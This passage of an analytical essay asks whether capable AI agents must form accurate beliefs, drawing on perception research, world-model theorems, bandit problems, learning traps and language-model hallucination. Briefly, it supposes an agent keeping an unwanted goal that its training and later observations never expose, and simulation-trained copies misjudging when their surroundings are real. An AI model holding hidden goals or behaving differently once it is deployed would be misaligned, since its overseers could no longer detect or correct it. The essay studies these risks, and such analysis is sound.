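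Levy thinks that many of the others never believed the story, and he cites a study that flagged 55 per cent of professed believers as probably insincere. That still leaves many who may have believed it but stayed at home. Fear, distance or the detached kind of belief that Mercier describes could explain some of this inaction. Whatever the reason, they never tested the story as the man with the rifle did.

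### Thinking one knows how a zip works

Most people have false beliefs about how well they understand everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this. They first taught their subjects to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The subjects then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, including a zip and a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding again.

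Subjects rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests one possible reason people overestimate their understanding of a device: they confuse knowing how to use it with knowing how its parts interact. A person who zips up a jacket every morning may take each success as a sign that they understand zips. The mistake makes no difference until the zip jams or a psychologist asks them to explain how it works.

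It is less clear which beliefs people correct when they try to explain something. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies, in which the researchers committed to a plan in advance. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also said they knew less about how snow forms. Perhaps struggling with one explanation makes people more modest about their understanding in general. If so, a single failure can correct beliefs about many things the person has never tried to explain, but it could also lower their confidence in things they understand well.

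### Whether a belief can stay idle for good

A change of circumstances can make an idle belief matter. Sperber mentions Cosmas, a sixth-century monk who believed the Earth was flat and had travelled widely before he entered the monastery. Cosmas must have thought about his journeys with a flat Earth in mind, and the belief seems to have done him little harm. Someone who planned a flight across the Atlantic on the same assumption would get the route wrong.

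Suppose the second traveller, who has no use for the bridge today, has a 1 per cent chance of facing the first traveller's choice there next year. Inspecting it today is then worth 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 to them, as long as the bridge won't change before then and they won't be able to inspect it next year. If they can inspect it when they get there, they gain nothing by inspecting it now. An idle mistake is therefore most dangerous when it may start to matter too suddenly for its holder to check it first. A hotel guest can't explore the corridors during a fire, whereas someone writing an article about the star has time to look up how many planets it has.

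A belief can also affect action through other beliefs. Suppose the builder of the first traveller's bridge used the same timber for a second bridge, so that both are sound or both are rotten. The traveller will never cross the second bridge, but inspecting it is worth 5 to them, the same as inspecting the first. A false belief that the second bridge is sound isn't idle, because it gives them a reason to trust the first. Much of what people believe works in the background like this. Van Leeuwen points out that if you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, you will probably imagine it sinking, because you believe that it is marble and that marble sinks.

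But the traveller has to notice the connection. If they never wonder who built the two bridges, they can be wrong about the second without acting any differently at the first. An agent that reasons better will draw more conclusions from each of its beliefs, so fewer of its mistakes will be idle. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a false belief becomes harder to maintain as a mind gets better at prediction.

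Even so, some beliefs probably never affect action. Someone may think that Julius Caesar had an odd number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon. They may be wrong, but no trace of the number survives, and it is hard to imagine a plan whose success would depend on it. Plantinga's witch believers are nearly another example, since giving up their belief in witches wouldn't change what they hunt or run from.

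A belief that stays idle never makes its holder less capable. Beliefs that are idle in training but matter afterwards are more serious for the argument about AI, because that argument is about what happens in new situations. A company might train an agent to build chairs and then ask it to plan observations of faint stars. Building chairs would not have corrected a mistaken belief about the stars, or an unwanted goal that made no difference in the workshop. Once the agent began observing, it could discover that its belief about the stars was wrong, but the observations could not reveal that it had the wrong goal.

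## Whether many different goals force accurate beliefs

Suppose the agent that builds chairs must also navigate at night, mark school essays and set questions for a quiz. Each new task gives it a use for facts it could previously ignore. With enough tasks, it should have few idle beliefs, because almost any fact will matter to at least one task. Idle beliefs would then be a problem mainly for narrow agents, but the argument about AI concerns very broad ones.

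Cognitive scientists have debated whether many different goals force accurate beliefs in the context of evolution and the senses. Computer scientists have proved related theorems about what a successful agent must have learned about its environment.

### Perception that is useful but not accurate

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, holds that evolution has given people useful senses rather than accurate ones. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a file's icon may be blue and rectangular although the file is neither. *Objects of consciousness* argues that the lion someone sees is likewise a symbol that guides their behaviour and almost surely doesn't resemble whatever produces it.

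*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary creature that feeds on a resource called "stuph" and sees only two shades of grey. One variety sees light grey where there is a lot of stuph and dark grey where there is little. Another sees light grey where there is a medium amount and dark grey where there is more or less than that. If more stuph is always better, the first variety eats better. If a medium amount is best, the second does, because it can feed wherever it sees light grey. Its perception is useful because it doesn't distinguish too much from too little. Many real needs also have a best amount somewhere in the middle. For example, both too little and too much oxygen are fatal to people.

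The paper also proves that, counting every possible way of assigning payoffs, payoffs hardly ever follow the order of quantities in the world. With 11 amounts and 11 possible payoffs, for example, only about one assignment in 800,000 has a payoff that never falls as the amount rises. But this count includes a vast number of assignments in which the payoff varies randomly from one amount to the next. Real payoffs are usually similar for similar amounts. If they weren't, a creature would gain nothing by perceiving amounts.

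### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The best-known mathematical support for Hoffman's view is *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues. It compares two ways of choosing between things that an animal can't identify with certainty. The "Truth" strategy decides what each thing most probably is, then picks the one that would be worth more if those guesses were right. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over everything each thing might be, then picks the thing with the higher average.

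In their example there are three foods, which give the animal one of two signals. Call the signals red and green. Foods A and C look green three times out of four, and food B looks red three times out of four. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Food | Benefit | Share of all food | Probability if it looks red | Probability if it looks green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
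| B | 4 | 3/7 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/7 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

An animal using the Truth strategy judges red food to be B and green food to be C. Since B is worth more than C, it eats the red food and gets (20 + 36 + 9) ÷ 13 = 5 on average. An animal using the Fitness-only strategy notices that green food is more likely than red food to be the very nourishing A, so it eats the green food and gets 4 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 6.6 on average.

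According to the theorem, if the payoffs and prior probabilities were chosen at random, the Fitness-only strategy would drive the Truth strategy to extinction with a probability of at least (*n* − 3) ÷ (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of different signals. That minimum is a third for four signals and 98 per cent for a hundred. The proof estimates how often the two strategies would favour the same signal, but ignores that both favourites depend on the same payoffs. If each signal could come from only one state of the world, the strategies would always agree.

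A more serious difficulty is that both animals have the same accurate probabilities, and the loser is the one that ignores most of them. Similarly, if the traveller should cross only when more than about 91 per cent sure that the bridge is sound, it would be wrong to cross at 90 per cent just because the bridge is probably sound. The theorem shows that an animal can lose by ignoring uncertainty, but not that false beliefs serve it better than true ones.

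Prakash and colleagues say they gave both strategies these probabilities so that the two could compete on equal terms, though they doubt that perception infers anything about the objective world. They say the theorem still holds if payoffs change over time, because at any moment both strategies face the same payoffs. But an animal using the Fitness-only strategy can adapt to new payoffs only because it still has probabilities for A, B and C. If it remembered only that green food is worth 6.6, it would have to relearn the food's value whenever its needs changed.

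### Changing goals and fixed senses

In 2012, Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh considered whether an animal with many different needs would evolve more accurate perception. They saw no reason in principle why it should, but left the question open for someone to model. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues modelled it in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022).

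Berke and colleagues begin with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog only laid eggs, it wouldn't need to tell very salty pools from fresh ones, because its eggs hatch in neither. But if it also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, it needs to tell the two apart. It could still manage with two misleading views of the pools if its eyes switched between them depending on whether it was hungry. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception doesn't switch like this. People who know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long still see one as longer.

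Berke and colleagues simulated creatures that chose among amounts of a resource, numbered 1 to 11, but saw each amount as either red or green. A payoff curve gave the benefit of each amount. The creatures always knew which curve applied, worked out which colour was worth more under it, and chose something of that colour. Those that gathered more had more offspring, which inherited their colour scheme with occasional random changes. Berke and colleagues called a scheme *veridical*, meaning true to reality, if every amount in one colour was smaller than every amount in the other.

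With a single payoff curve, a veridical scheme was the most common one at the end of 8 per cent of simulations. This rose to 12 per cent with five curves and 97 per cent with 2,000. Two curves were enough if they were sufficiently different. A veridical scheme was the most common in every simulation where the two curves overlapped by about a tenth, and in 91 per cent of those where they overlapped by about half.

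"Veridical" is a modest standard here, because these creatures could tell only whether an amount was high or low. The result also assumes that the senses stay fixed while goals change, which psychologists disagree about. Berke and colleagues accept that a creature that can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks could devote a separate, distorted dimension to each task. A machine with enough spare capacity might likewise learn a separate rule for each task instead of one accurate picture for all of them.

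Even a single need may require more accuracy than Hoffman's examples suggest. In 2015, Anderson pointed out that an animal often has to correct a bad situation as well as recognize it, an objection Dalla Riva recounts in *Between Interface and Truth*. If the animal perceives only that its supply of something is bad, it can't tell whether to look for more or less.

Dalla Riva also proves a theorem that explains the simulations. Each task *f* assigns a value to every state of the world, and an agent with fixed perception has to estimate that value from what it perceives. The theorem measures how much the difference between two states matters by averaging over the tasks:

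σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = E[(*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))²].

Suppose an agent can't tell two states apart but can distinguish them from all others. If the states occur with probabilities *p* and *q*, confusing them adds σ² × *pq* ÷ (*p* + *q*) to the agent's average squared error, where σ² is the squared difference between the best responses to the two states, averaged over tasks. This added error is zero only when the best response is the same in both states for every task. An agent that can have enough distinct perceptions therefore does best by distinguishing exactly those states that require different responses in some task. Adding a task can make more distinctions necessary, but it never makes an existing one unnecessary.

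Suppose two mushrooms are equally nourishing, but only one of them dyes cloth. A creature that only eats mushrooms can treat them as the same without loss. Once it starts dyeing cloth, treating them as the same makes it do worse. If the mushrooms also differ in how many spores they have, but none of its tasks depends on that, it never has to learn that difference. Confusing rare things also does little harm. If each of the two mushrooms makes up a thousandth of what the creature finds, confusing them adds only 0.0005 × σ² to its error.

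Under the theorem, perception is accurate if it distinguishes the right things from each other, no matter what it represents them as. Plantinga's tribe believe everything is a witch, but they would count as perceiving accurately because they never confuse one thing with another.

### Planning with a false model

Many AI agents plan using a *world model*, a component that predicts what each action will lead to and how much reward it will earn. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how false a world model can be without spoiling the plans. A typical planner judges a state *s* by calculating

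E[*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the state that follows, *v* is the planner's current estimate of what each state is worth, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average depends on the policy the agent is following. Two world models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of estimates, if they always give the same answer to this calculation.

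Imagine a delivery robot that can reach its destination equally well by a left-hand or a right-hand corridor. Its world model predicts that a certain door opens onto the left-hand corridor, when it opens onto the right-hand one. If the robot values both corridors equally, it assigns the same value to going through the door as it would if the prediction were true. Suppose its owners also want it to water a plant in the left-hand corridor. The corridors then differ in value, and the mistake will spoil some of the robot's plans.

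Grimm and colleagues prove that requiring a model to be right about more policies and estimates rules out more false models, until only the true one is left. In a world with *S* states and *A* actions, a model that must be right about *m* independent policies and *k* independent estimates has at most *S*(*SA* − *mk*) free numbers in its predictions about states. With 10 states and 4 actions, the model starts with 360 free numbers. Four policies and five estimates leave at most 200 free, and four policies and ten estimates leave none.

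In practice, an agent with limited capacity may do better if its model leaves out details that don't affect its decisions. The researchers tested world models too small to represent everything, on simple problems such as finding a way through four rooms. Models trained to be value equivalent led to better decisions than models trained to predict each next state accurately, and the advantage was greatest when the model was smallest.

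In a sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) kept the reward fixed and considered only correct estimates of what a policy would earn. This time, some false models remained even when they had to give the right value for every possible policy. Planning with any of the remaining models still leads to the best possible behaviour. Such a model can predict anything about features that don't affect reward, such as the background of an image. The researchers argue that MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns roughly this kind of model.

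Varied behaviour doesn't force accurate beliefs if it all serves one reward. A delivery robot rewarded only for deliveries could try every route in a building and still believe that the wallpaper changes colour at midnight, because that belief doesn't affect its deliveries. The goals have to vary too, or the world has to change in ways that affect the reward.

### Agents that must have an accurate model

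Conversely, two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show what an agent must have learned if it succeeds. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent keeps making good decisions when the world around it changes, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct what causes what.

Their method is to vary the world gradually and find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet without one, so it should carry the umbrella if the chance of rain is above a quarter. An observer doesn't know the natural chance of rain, *p*, but has a machine that can force it to rain. The observer tells the agent that the machine will do so with probability *q*, and raises *q* until the agent picks up its umbrella. If that happens at *q* = 1/16, the observer can solve

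1/16 + (15/16)*p* = 1/4

and find that *p* = 0.2. The agent never stated this probability, but it couldn't have made the right choice at every setting of the machine without being sensitive to it.

Richens and Everitt extend this reasoning to whole networks of causes. They assume that the agent responds well to a very wide range of changes in every variable, that the best decision depends on the state of the world, and that the agent's decision doesn't alter the conditions that determine its payoff. Under these assumptions, a perfect agent's choices reveal the full causal structure among all the variables that affect its payoff, directly or indirectly, except in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, the structure reconstructed from its choices may lack weak causal links, and the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Like Grimm and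 colleagues' result, this one doesn't constrain beliefs about variables that don't affect the payoff.

The two researchers also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. This is an exact version of Yudkowsky's point that if an alien began paying for paperclips, people could use what they already know about steel and wire.

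Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changing worlds with changing goals. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can see and can get to, and whose rules never change. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. An observer can work out an estimate of *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

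√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer does this by offering the agent a choice between incompatible goals. For example, the observer might ask the agent to press an unreliable button 100 times and aim for either more than 30 successes or at most 30. The agent must show by its first move which goal it has chosen. If it chooses well, its choice shows which outcome is more likely. By repeating the test with numbers other than 30, the observer can find out roughly how often the button works.

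Suppose δ is 0.1 and the agent can manage goals of 101 steps. If the button works half the time, the estimate will be within about 7 percentage points of the truth, or within about 2 if the agent can manage goals of 1,001 steps. But if the button works only once in a hundred presses, goals of 101 steps allow an error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may behave as if the button never worked. The bound rules this out only for an agent that can manage goals of more than about 220 steps.

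Short-sighted agents don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the size of these probabilities if its next action decides whether it achieves each of its goals. It can pick the better of two buttons by knowing which works more often, without knowing whether they work 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 20 and 10.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent knows the causal relations between things that happen at the same moment. An agent may know that a barometer's needle and the air pressure fall together, and plan well without knowing which causes the other. It would go wrong only if someone jammed the needle, which changes the world rather than the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

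Assuming near-optimal success on every goal is demanding, because real agents fail completely at some goals. The researchers therefore trained agents in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the observer could still recover a fairly accurate model of the world from its choices, and the average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. Two papers from 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and *What Capable Agents Must Know*, cover agents that see only part of their surroundings or act under uncertainty.

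### From success to correction

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on training language models to simulate environments, cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That reading is fair for agents that meet the theorem's conditions, but the word "contain" in the 2025 paper's title is easy to misunderstand. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer could extract a model from the agent's choices, not that the agent consults one. Many cyclists can turn a corner but give a wrong account of how they do it. Similarly, an AI could act as if a probability were 0.2 and give a different figure when asked.

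The theorems also assume that the agent succeeds. They imply that an agent with a badly wrong picture of some common event will do worse than it could on some goal. This is good support for the first premise of the capabilities-generalize-further argument, that false beliefs cause failures, but not for the second, that learning removes the cause. The agent would still have to encounter the failure and identify the false belief that caused it.

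A general-purpose AI has far more varied goals than a chair builder, so it should have fewer false beliefs about common events that affect its work. But a goal can expose an error only if the AI has pursued that goal.

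## Rare events and options never tried

A village stands beside a river that floods badly about once in 200 years. The villagers believe it never floods and have built their houses at the water's edge. The belief affected where they built, because they would have chosen higher ground if they had known the truth. But someone who lives there for 60 years has about a 74 per cent chance of never seeing a flood.

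A mistaken belief can also stop people from finding the evidence against it. One villager felt sick after eating a local mushroom and has refused it ever since. The mushroom was harmless, but they won't find out unless they try it again. Some disasters kill everyone who could have learned from them, such as a dam burst that wipes out a village where everyone thought the dam was safe.

People would discover their mistake about the river if they watched it for more years, and their mistake about the mushroom if they ate it again. Only indirect evidence can help them with the dam.

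### Events too rare to sample

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read about gambles with people who tried them out. In the study, 100 students in Israel made a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the possible prizes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed each as often as they liked to see sample results, and then chose which to play for real money.

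Students chose between 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 32 points, which is worth 3.2 on average. Of those who read the description, 48 per cent took the gamble, compared with 20 per cent of those who sampled. The difference went the other way when the rare result was bad. When the choice was between 3 points for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4, 36 per cent of the readers took the gamble, compared with 88 per cent of the samplers. In both cases the samplers acted as if the rare result was less likely than it was.

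One reason is that the students took few samples. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times before choosing. The median for the gamble with the prize of 32 was seven presses, which leaves a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the prize. Eighteen of the 25 students never saw it.

Small samples tend to make more people underestimate how often a rare event happens than overestimate it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source that produces an event a tenth of the time, they should see it twice on average, but about 392 will see it less often and 323 more often. The average is still right because a few people see the event many times.

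Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that this sampling error explains the whole result, so people may not be giving rare events too little weight. Barron and Ursino argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that the effect goes beyond sampling error. If Fox and Hadar are right, the students drew sensible conclusions from misleading samples. A better reasoner with the same samples could have allowed for unseen prizes but couldn't have known how large they were.

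People can partly solve the problem by pooling their experience. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who vaccinates 1,000 children has about a 93 per cent chance of never seeing a seizure, but a health agency can combine reports from many doctors. The villagers can't do this by asking their neighbours, who have all watched the same river, so they need older records or records from other rivers. Thousands of copies of an AI model could also pool what they observe, but if their training never included some event, they would all lack the same evidence. For example, copies trained almost entirely in simulations might all misjudge the rare occasion when their surroundings are real.

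### Giving up on the better option

A learner often decides how many observations to make based partly on what it already believes. Economists and computer scientists study this with *bandit problems*, named after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses which machine to play and sees only that machine's result.

Suppose a familiar machine pays out one coin half the time. A new machine pays out one coin either 70 or 30 per cent of the time, and an agent thinks it is 60 per cent likely to be the better kind. The agent therefore expects the new machine to pay an average of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 coins per play, which is more than 0.5, so it tries the new machine.

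By Bayes' rule, each win multiplies the odds that the new machine is good by 7/3, and each loss multiplies them by 3/7. A win and a loss cancel out, so only the difference between the number of wins and losses matters. The odds start at 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Once losses outnumber wins by one, the odds are 9/14, a probability of about 0.39, and the machine's expected payout has fallen to about 0.46. An agent that looks only one play ahead then goes back to the familiar machine. Playing that machine gives it no information about the new one, so it never tries the new one again.

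How often does this happen if the new machine is in fact good? Let *r* be the probability that losses ever outnumber wins by one. The agent may lose its first play, with probability 0.3. Or it may win, with probability 0.7, and then fall back by one loss twice, each time with probability *r*. So

*r* = 0.3 + 0.7*r*².

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. The correct one is 3/7, because a good machine wins more often than it loses, so the agent may never fall behind. The agent therefore has a 43 per cent chance of permanently abandoning the better machine. If the machine is bad, the agent is certain to abandon it, after 2.5 plays on average.

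The agent has reasoned correctly. When it quits, it thinks there is a 39 per cent chance that it is leaving a good machine, and 39 per cent of agents that quit in this way do leave a good machine and never find out.

An agent that cares about later plays will accept more losses before quitting, because it could use what it learns for a long time. If it quits only when losses outnumber wins by *k*, its chance of abandoning a good machine is (3/7)ᵏ. The table shows the best policy for agents with different levels of patience.

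| Value of a coin on the next play, compared with one now | Excess of losses at which the agent quits | Chance of abandoning a good machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% |

The risk shrinks quickly but never reaches zero as long as the agent values later coins less than present ones. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies this idea to a shop that doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price, and shows that even a shop following the best long-run policy may never learn which price is best. The starting beliefs matter too, since an agent that looks one play ahead would never have tried the new machine if it had thought the machine was less than 50% likely to be the good kind.

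### The hot stove effect and learning traps

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the same pattern in people and organizations the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. A risky option produces bad results more often than a safe one with the same average, so learners who drop whatever has just gone badly end up avoiding risks, including good ones. Denrell and March offer this as another explanation for the caution and resistance to change that people often attribute to temperament or culture.

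Overestimates don't last in the same way, because a learner who thinks too highly of an option keeps choosing it and is disappointed. Denrell's later paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to learners who choose a disappointing option less often but don't avoid it completely. Suppose each meal at a restaurant is equally likely to deserve 2 or 8 points. A diner whose first meal was bad goes back once, and one whose first meal was good goes back three times. On average, the first diner ends up rating the restaurant at (2 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.5 and the second at (8 + 15) ÷ 4 = 5.75. These ratings average about 4.6, which is below the true 5.

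Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied *learning traps*, stable false beliefs that survive extensive experience. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, describe their main task, in which people decided whether to collect honey from pictured bees. People gained 1 point for collecting from a friendly bee and lost 3 for collecting from a dangerous one. The bees differed in four features, and only bees with a certain combination of two, such as six legs and a striped body, were dangerous.

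Of every 16 bees, 4 were dangerous, so someone who learned the full rule would approach the other 12 and earn 12 points. But many people noticed that six-legged bees sometimes cost them points, and began to avoid all six-legged bees. They then approached only 8 bees and earned 8 points. Every bee they approached was friendly, so nothing they saw contradicted their rule. Fewer than a quarter of people learned the full rule when they saw results only for the bees they approached, but most learned it when they also saw whether the bees they avoided were dangerous.

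Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 215 adults online. Of those who had the original payoffs and saw results only for bees they approached, 39 per cent were using a one-feature rule at the end. Another group had the payoffs reversed, so that most bees took away 1 point and a quarter gave 3. In that group, the odds of using the full rule rather than the incomplete one were about eight times higher. Li and colleagues think that frequent losses made people pay more attention. But the reversal would also show people that the incomplete rule was wrong, because someone who approached every six-legged bee would now lose points on half of them.

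Researchers disagree about whether the trap requires bad results. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave people a choice between two bags containing the same mixture of coloured balls. They first arranged the draws to make one bag seem better, then let people choose freely. The false preference did not last when people were trying to win money, but there were signs that it did when they were trying to avoid something unpleasant. In an earlier experiment by Harris and colleagues, where people could both win and lose points, a similar preference lasted if wins were frequent. Since the bags were identical, preferring one did not make people's results worse in either experiment. The bee experiment is stronger evidence that people can keep a false belief that leaves them worse off.

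It is hard to get people out of such a trap by explaining a better rule to them, or even by showing it in use. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) let trapped people watch a partner use the best rule. This helped a significant number of them, but most stayed trapped. Children may be less likely to fall into the trap. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a similar task and learned its true structure better, although exploring can lose them points.

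### Which false beliefs patient people keep

Whole societies can get stuck in the same way. Suppose everyone believes that lightning strikes anyone who commits a crime. Nobody commits one, so nobody sees a criminal escape the lightning. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a situation in which everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about actions nobody takes. In the better-known *Nash equilibrium*, each person also has to be right about what would happen if they alone acted differently. David Levine, who helped introduce the idea of self-confirming equilibrium in 1993, explains in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* that people learn the results of their own actions by being there, but have to experiment to learn about anything else.

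Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, asked which of these false beliefs would survive if people were rational and patient enough to experiment. (They call any false belief a superstition.) Their example is the second law of Hammurabi, a Babylonian king, which required someone accused of a crime to jump into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser got their house. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused got the accuser's house. The law seems to rest on the belief that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine wondered why a ruler would need a river, witnesses and judges when he could simply announce that lightning would strike the guilty.

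A draft of *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005) answers this with a simplified game. Suppose a crime is worth 20 to the criminal, drowning or execution is worth −100, and the river drowns half of those who jump in, guilty or not. A witness to a crime must accuse either the criminal or an innocent enemy, and accusing the enemy is worth an extra 20.

A witness who tells the truth can expect −50, because there is an even chance that the criminal will survive and the witness will be executed. A lie is actually worth 20 − 50 = −30, so the witness would do better to lie. But a witness who falsely believes that the innocent never drown in the river expects a lie to bring 20 − 100 = −80, and so tells the truth. When witnesses tell the truth, criminals can expect 20 − 50 = −30, which deters them from crime.

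Young people who grow up with the story about lightning can test it whenever they like. If they are patient, they will commit a few crimes, find that lightning is no more likely to strike them than anyone else, stop believing the story, and carry on committing crimes. Young people who grow up with the river law will also try a few crimes, but witnesses accuse them, the river punishes half of them, and they correctly learn that crime leaves them worse off. Crime then becomes rare, so there are few chances to test a false accusation.

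Because these chances are rare, a test is hardly worth the risk. Imagine a witness who values each period at 99 per cent of the one before. If they witnessed a crime in every period, learning that lying benefits them would be worth up to 20 × 99 = 1,980. If they witness a crime only once in 1,000 periods, it is worth about 2, which is less than the 30 they expect to lose by testing.

Fudenberg and Levine prove that the belief about the river can survive however patient people are, if their starting beliefs favour it strongly enough. It may also fail to survive, since a society where crime is common and witnesses lie is also stable. In general, patient learners correct false beliefs about what follows from a single departure from normal behaviour, but they may keep false beliefs about what follows from two, such as a crime and then a false accusation.

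The result depends on how rarely the opportunity arises. If some people always commit crimes for other reasons, witnesses who are patient enough will find it worth testing the river and will learn that the belief is false. A man who could commit a crime himself and blame it on someone else could run the test as often as he liked. People will also eventually discover the truth if random mistakes occasionally lead them to take every possible action in every situation. Developers often make AI agents take some random actions in training for much the same reason. But an agent that departs at random from its usual behaviour in 1 per cent of its decisions will do so twice in a row only about once in 10,000 pairs of decisions.

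### Dangers that leave nobody to learn

People who drown in the river can't learn from it, but Fudenberg and Levine leave this out of their model. They suggest thinking of each player as a family or a gang that remembers what happened to its members. They add that survivors have the most important knowledge, which is that false accusers often go unpunished.

No one can remember a disaster that killed everyone. Whether the chance of human extinction in a given century is one in ten or one in ten thousand, anyone who looks back over history will see that humanity has survived so far. Philosophers disagree about how far this survival counts as evidence that the danger is small. People can still learn about such dangers from events that leave survivors, such as smaller asteroid impacts, and from theories tested on other phenomena.

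An AI in training can learn from its own destruction, as long as its developers and their records survive. A program that crashes a simulated car a thousand times receives a low score each time, and each score helps adjust its policy. It could not learn this way from an accident that also ended the training.

### Facts that a language model has seen once

Language models have a similar problem with rare facts. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. A false belief would probably have produced the same date each time, so the model seems to have had no belief about the date and guessed.

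"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a method invented by Alan Turing to estimate a model's minimum error rate for birthdays. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and ten of them are the only one of their species on the list. Turing's method estimates that the next bird has a 10 in 100 chance of belonging to a species that isn't on the list. Likewise, the birthdays that appear once in the training text indicate how many never appeared, and the model can only guess those.

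The exact theorem concerns questions whose answers follow no pattern. It holds for a given training text with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and each question has at least *m* wrong answers, then

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures the model's *miscalibration*, or how far its probabilities differ from actual frequencies. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates for each birthday, *s* = 0.2 and perfect calibration, the model must get at least about 18 per cent of its answers wrong.

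A model can escape this minimum by being badly calibrated in a harmless way. For example, it could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. But such a model would predict text poorly, so pretraining doesn't produce it. Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, which later reinforcement learning may disturb.

The minimum error rate also varies with the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggest that half of all posts about everyday events might appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the events it described. But they expect few titles of published articles to be missing from the training data, so their theorem doesn't explain why models make up references. *Innovation* (2026) describes a version of their result in which a calibrated model's error rate roughly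 equals the share of facts it has never seen. Under those assumptions, almost all errors would come from facts the model hasn't seen.

Developers could still teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the confidence threshold for answering and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90 per cent, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. The expected score for an answer that is right with probability *c* is then *c* − 9(1 − *c*) = 10*c* − 9 points, which is positive only if *c* is above 0.9.

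More exploration would not solve this problem, although it would help the villager who avoids mushrooms. A model that tries saying "I don't know" under the usual grading correctly learns that this answer earns no points. Searching the internet would help the model find many rare facts, but whenever the search failed, guessing would still score better than saying "I don't know".

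## Superstition and causal confusion in learned behaviour

The villager who avoids mushrooms never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. Other learners see plenty of evidence but draw the wrong lesson, because two things keep happening together and only one affects the outcome.

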